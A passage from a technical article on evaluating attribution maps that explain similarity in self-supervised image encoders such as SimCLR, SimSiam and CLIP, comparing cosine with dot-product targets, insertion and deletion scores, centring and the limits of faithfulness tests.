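The maps were scored by insertion and deletion. Deletion starts with the original image and replaces its pixels with blurred ones, beginning with those most important according to the map. Insertion starts with the blurred image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order. At each step, a linear classifier on $h$ gives the probability of the corpus class, and the score is the average of these probabilities across all steps. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

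The table gives insertion scores for images from the same class as the corpus. "Self" means similarity to the image itself, so combining it with cosine and RISE gives RELAX's target. Ranking the pixels at random gives scores of 0.269 for SimCLR and 0.329 for SimSiam.

| Encoder and method | Self, cosine | Self, dot product | COCOA, cosine | COCOA, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, RISE | 0.396 | 0.414 | 0.456 | 0.465 |
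| SimCLR, Integrated Gradients | 0.362 | 0.364 | 0.422 | 0.415 |
| SimSiam, RISE | 0.630 | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.664 |
| SimSiam, Integrated Gradients | 0.403 | 0.343 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Cosine does not clearly outperform the dot product on SimCLR and SimSiam, as one would expect it to if the cosine in the loss made cosine the right way to compare $h$. With RISE, the dot product does slightly better than cosine on RELAX's own target for SimCLR, and the difference is larger than the confidence intervals. For COCOA with RISE, the scores are nearly equal on both encoders.

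Cosine clearly wins only for self-similarity on SimSiam with Integrated Gradients, where the dot product barely beats a random ranking. But the dot product has the better deletion score for the same maps, 0.237 compared with 0.249 for cosine, so the two tests give opposite results even here.

With COCOA, insertion scores for cosine and dot product differ by at most 0.009 across the three encoders and three attribution methods that Lin and colleagues tried. The small difference is probably due to the foil. A pixel that lengthens the feature without changing its direction raises the feature's dot product with both the corpus images and the foil images, so most of the effect cancels.

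Without a foil, the better measure depends on whether the image belongs to the corpus class. The dot product had the higher insertion score in seven of nine comparisons when it did, and cosine had the higher score in eight of nine when it didn't. With a corpus from a different class, for example, cosine scored 0.086 on SimSiam with RISE, while the dot product scored 0.070, which was no better than random. Suppose the image shows a dog and the corpus shows cats. The dog's pixels make the image's feature vector longer, which can raise its dot product with the cats' features even though the image looks no more like a cat. That increase in length doesn't affect cosine, so cosine should work better when the classes differ.

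The foil also provides a partial test of centring. COCOA's target equals the dot product of the image's normalised feature with

$$\text{average corpus direction}-\text{average foil direction}$$

and if the foil is a random sample of images, as it was here, this subtracts the average direction from one side of the comparison, whereas full centring changes both sides. With cosine and RISE, adding the foil raised insertion from 0.394 to 0.456 on SimCLR and from 0.588 to 0.663 on SimSiam. These gains are much larger than any difference between cosine and dot product for the same target with RISE on these two encoders. What one subtracts from the features may therefore matter more than whether one normalises them.

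### Why a high score does not make an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if the pixels it highlights determine the number it explains. Lin and colleagues tested this by repeating the insertion and deletion tests with COCOA's own target in place of the class probability, and COCOA had the best scores. They call this a sanity check and find the result unsurprising, since the tests score methods on the same target that COCOA explains.

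The class probability is a more independent measure, but a map scores well on it by highlighting the pixels that matter for the class, which may not be all the pixels that matter for similarity. Suppose half of an encoder's feature for a photograph comes from the dog and half from the lawn. A faithful map of the photograph's similarity to itself must highlight both. A classifier needs only the dog, so an unfaithful map that left out the lawn would get a higher insertion score. A better result on this test therefore does not show that one similarity measure describes similarity in $h$ more accurately than another.

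Crabbé and van der Schaar tested explanation methods without a classifier. They hid the highest-scoring pixels of CIFAR-10 images and measured how far SimCLR's $h$ moved. Hiding these pixels moved it further than hiding random ones, and Integrated Gradients did best. But they measured the movement by Euclidean distance, so their test also depends on a choice of similarity measure. In the three-region example, the small dog's feature has a cosine of 1 with that of the whole photograph and the large dog's only 0.71, yet the large dog's is slightly closer in Euclidean distance (4.1 against 4.2). Scoring maps by Euclidean distance could therefore reverse a ranking based on cosine.

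Smooth maps also have an advantage in insertion tests. Lin and colleagues generated COCOA maps from networks with random weights and scored them in the same way. With RISE on SimSiam, these maps scored 0.455 on insertion, compared with 0.329 for random pixel rankings. RISE's masks produce smooth maps, so insertion restores whole patches of the image, which a classifier can recognise more easily than scattered pixels. The trained network reached 0.663, so more than a third of its lead over random rankings might come from smoothness alone. On deletion, the maps from random networks scored worse than random rankings, at 0.433 compared with 0.329, because deleting whole patches leaves other patches intact.

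This matters most when comparing different attribution methods. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.299 on insertion with the random SimSiam network, so the large gap between Integrated Gradients and RISE in the earlier table is weak evidence of which method is more faithful. Comparing cosine with dot product under the same method is safer.

Partly blurred or masked images are also unlike the training data, so an encoder may respond to them in odd ways. To address this, Crabbé and van der Schaar, working with a small network that removes noise from images of handwritten digits, removed the highest-scoring pixels from the whole dataset and trained a new network on the result. This raised the error more than removing random pixels did. Repeating the test for SimCLR on ImageNet would require a full training run for each combination of similarity measure and number of removed pixels.

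*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) ranks pixels by optimising the area under the insertion and deletion curves. A good score on these metrics therefore isn't independent evidence that the explanation is right.

*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi et al., 2026) studies encoders whose positive pairs come from labels. A supervised contrastive loss pulls together all images of the same class, so similarity and class should agree much more closely than in SimCLR. A test based on class probability therefore suits these encoders better than it suits SimCLR, though it still evaluates the class and not the similarity.

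### Explaining why two images are similar

In image retrieval, people usually want to know why the system returned a particular image, so the right thing to explain is the score it used to rank the images. If that score is the cosine of $h$, explaining it is correct regardless of the training loss.

The study of CT scans shows why an image's similarity to itself is not quite enough for this. It aimed to find scans similar to a query scan of the liver. Measured by relevance rank, 5.0% of the relevance fell on the liver for an encoder trained only on ImageNet, and SimSiam training on CT scans raised this to 13.6%. Varying the range of pixel intensities between the two views, to focus the encoder on liver tissue, raised it to 16.2%, though the results varied by about 3 points between runs.

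In one case, all five retrieved scans contained the liver, but the maps for the query and the results all highlighted the kidneys. This suggests that the system matched the scans by their kidneys, which often appear alongside the liver. But RELAX explains each scan separately, so it can't confirm that the kidneys made the scans similar. Using the retrieved scan as COCOA's corpus would test this more directly.

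Another option is to assign importance to pairs of regions, one from each image. For a ResNet this is simple at the last layer, because $h$ is the average of the features $u_p$ at $P$ positions. For two images,

$$h\cdot h'=\frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{p,q}u_p\cdot u'_q$$

so every pair of positions has its own share of the dot product. With the usual 49 positions there are 2,401 pairs. The cosine divides all of them by the same number, $\|h\|\,\|h'\|$, so cosine and dot product rank the pairs identically. Each position covers a large area of the image, so the result is coarse.

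Centring changes the ranking of the pairs. Suppose the average feature is (4, 0). One pair of positions has features (6, 0) and (4, 0), and another has (4, 2) and (4, 2). Their dot products are 24 and 20, so the first pair appears to contribute more. After centring, the dot products are 0 and 4, because the first pair was similar only in what most images have in common.

The same idea works for individual pixels, both in CLIP and in Siamese encoders, which apply one network to both inputs. Integrated Gradients can divide the change in an encoder's output between a reference input $r$ and the actual input $a$ into one vector $A_i$ for each input feature. Doing the same for the second encoder $g$, with reference $s$ and input $b$, gives

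$$\big(f(a)-f(r)\big)\cdot\big(g(b)-g(s)\big)=\sum_{i,j}A_i\cdot B_j$$

The term $A_i\cdot B_j$ is the contribution of one pair, such as a pixel and a word. The left side differs from the plain dot product because it subtracts the features of the reference inputs. The choice of reference, such as a blurred image or an empty caption, therefore determines how the features are centred. To explain a cosine this way, one can include the normalisation in $f$ and $g$.

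Similarity can also link an output to training examples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that lists the training data most similar to its output according to its own encoder. The paper notes that a similar example need not have caused the output. It also argues that if the same encoder feeds the prediction, the similarity reflects the model's actual representation rather than a metric imposed from outside. Using that encoder determines which vectors to compare, but not whether to compare them by cosine, dot product or distance. Crabbé and van der Schaar, for instance, ranked training images for SimCLR by the Euclidean distance between backbone features.

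CLIP's loss gives the best support for cosine, because it compares the same embeddings that people keep and compare after training. Lin and colleagues used captions as COCOA's corpus and foil, such as "This is a photo of a dog" against the same sentence about a cat. In their examples, the maps highlighted whichever animal the corpus caption named, and they also distinguished a bee from the flower it sat on. When the maps explained each image's similarity to itself, most were scattered and hard to interpret. CLIP's loss never compares two images, so it supports using cosine for the caption maps but not for the self-similarity maps. But the difference in results can't be attributed to the loss alone, because the caption maps also had a specific target and a foil, and Lin and colleagues showed only a handful of images.
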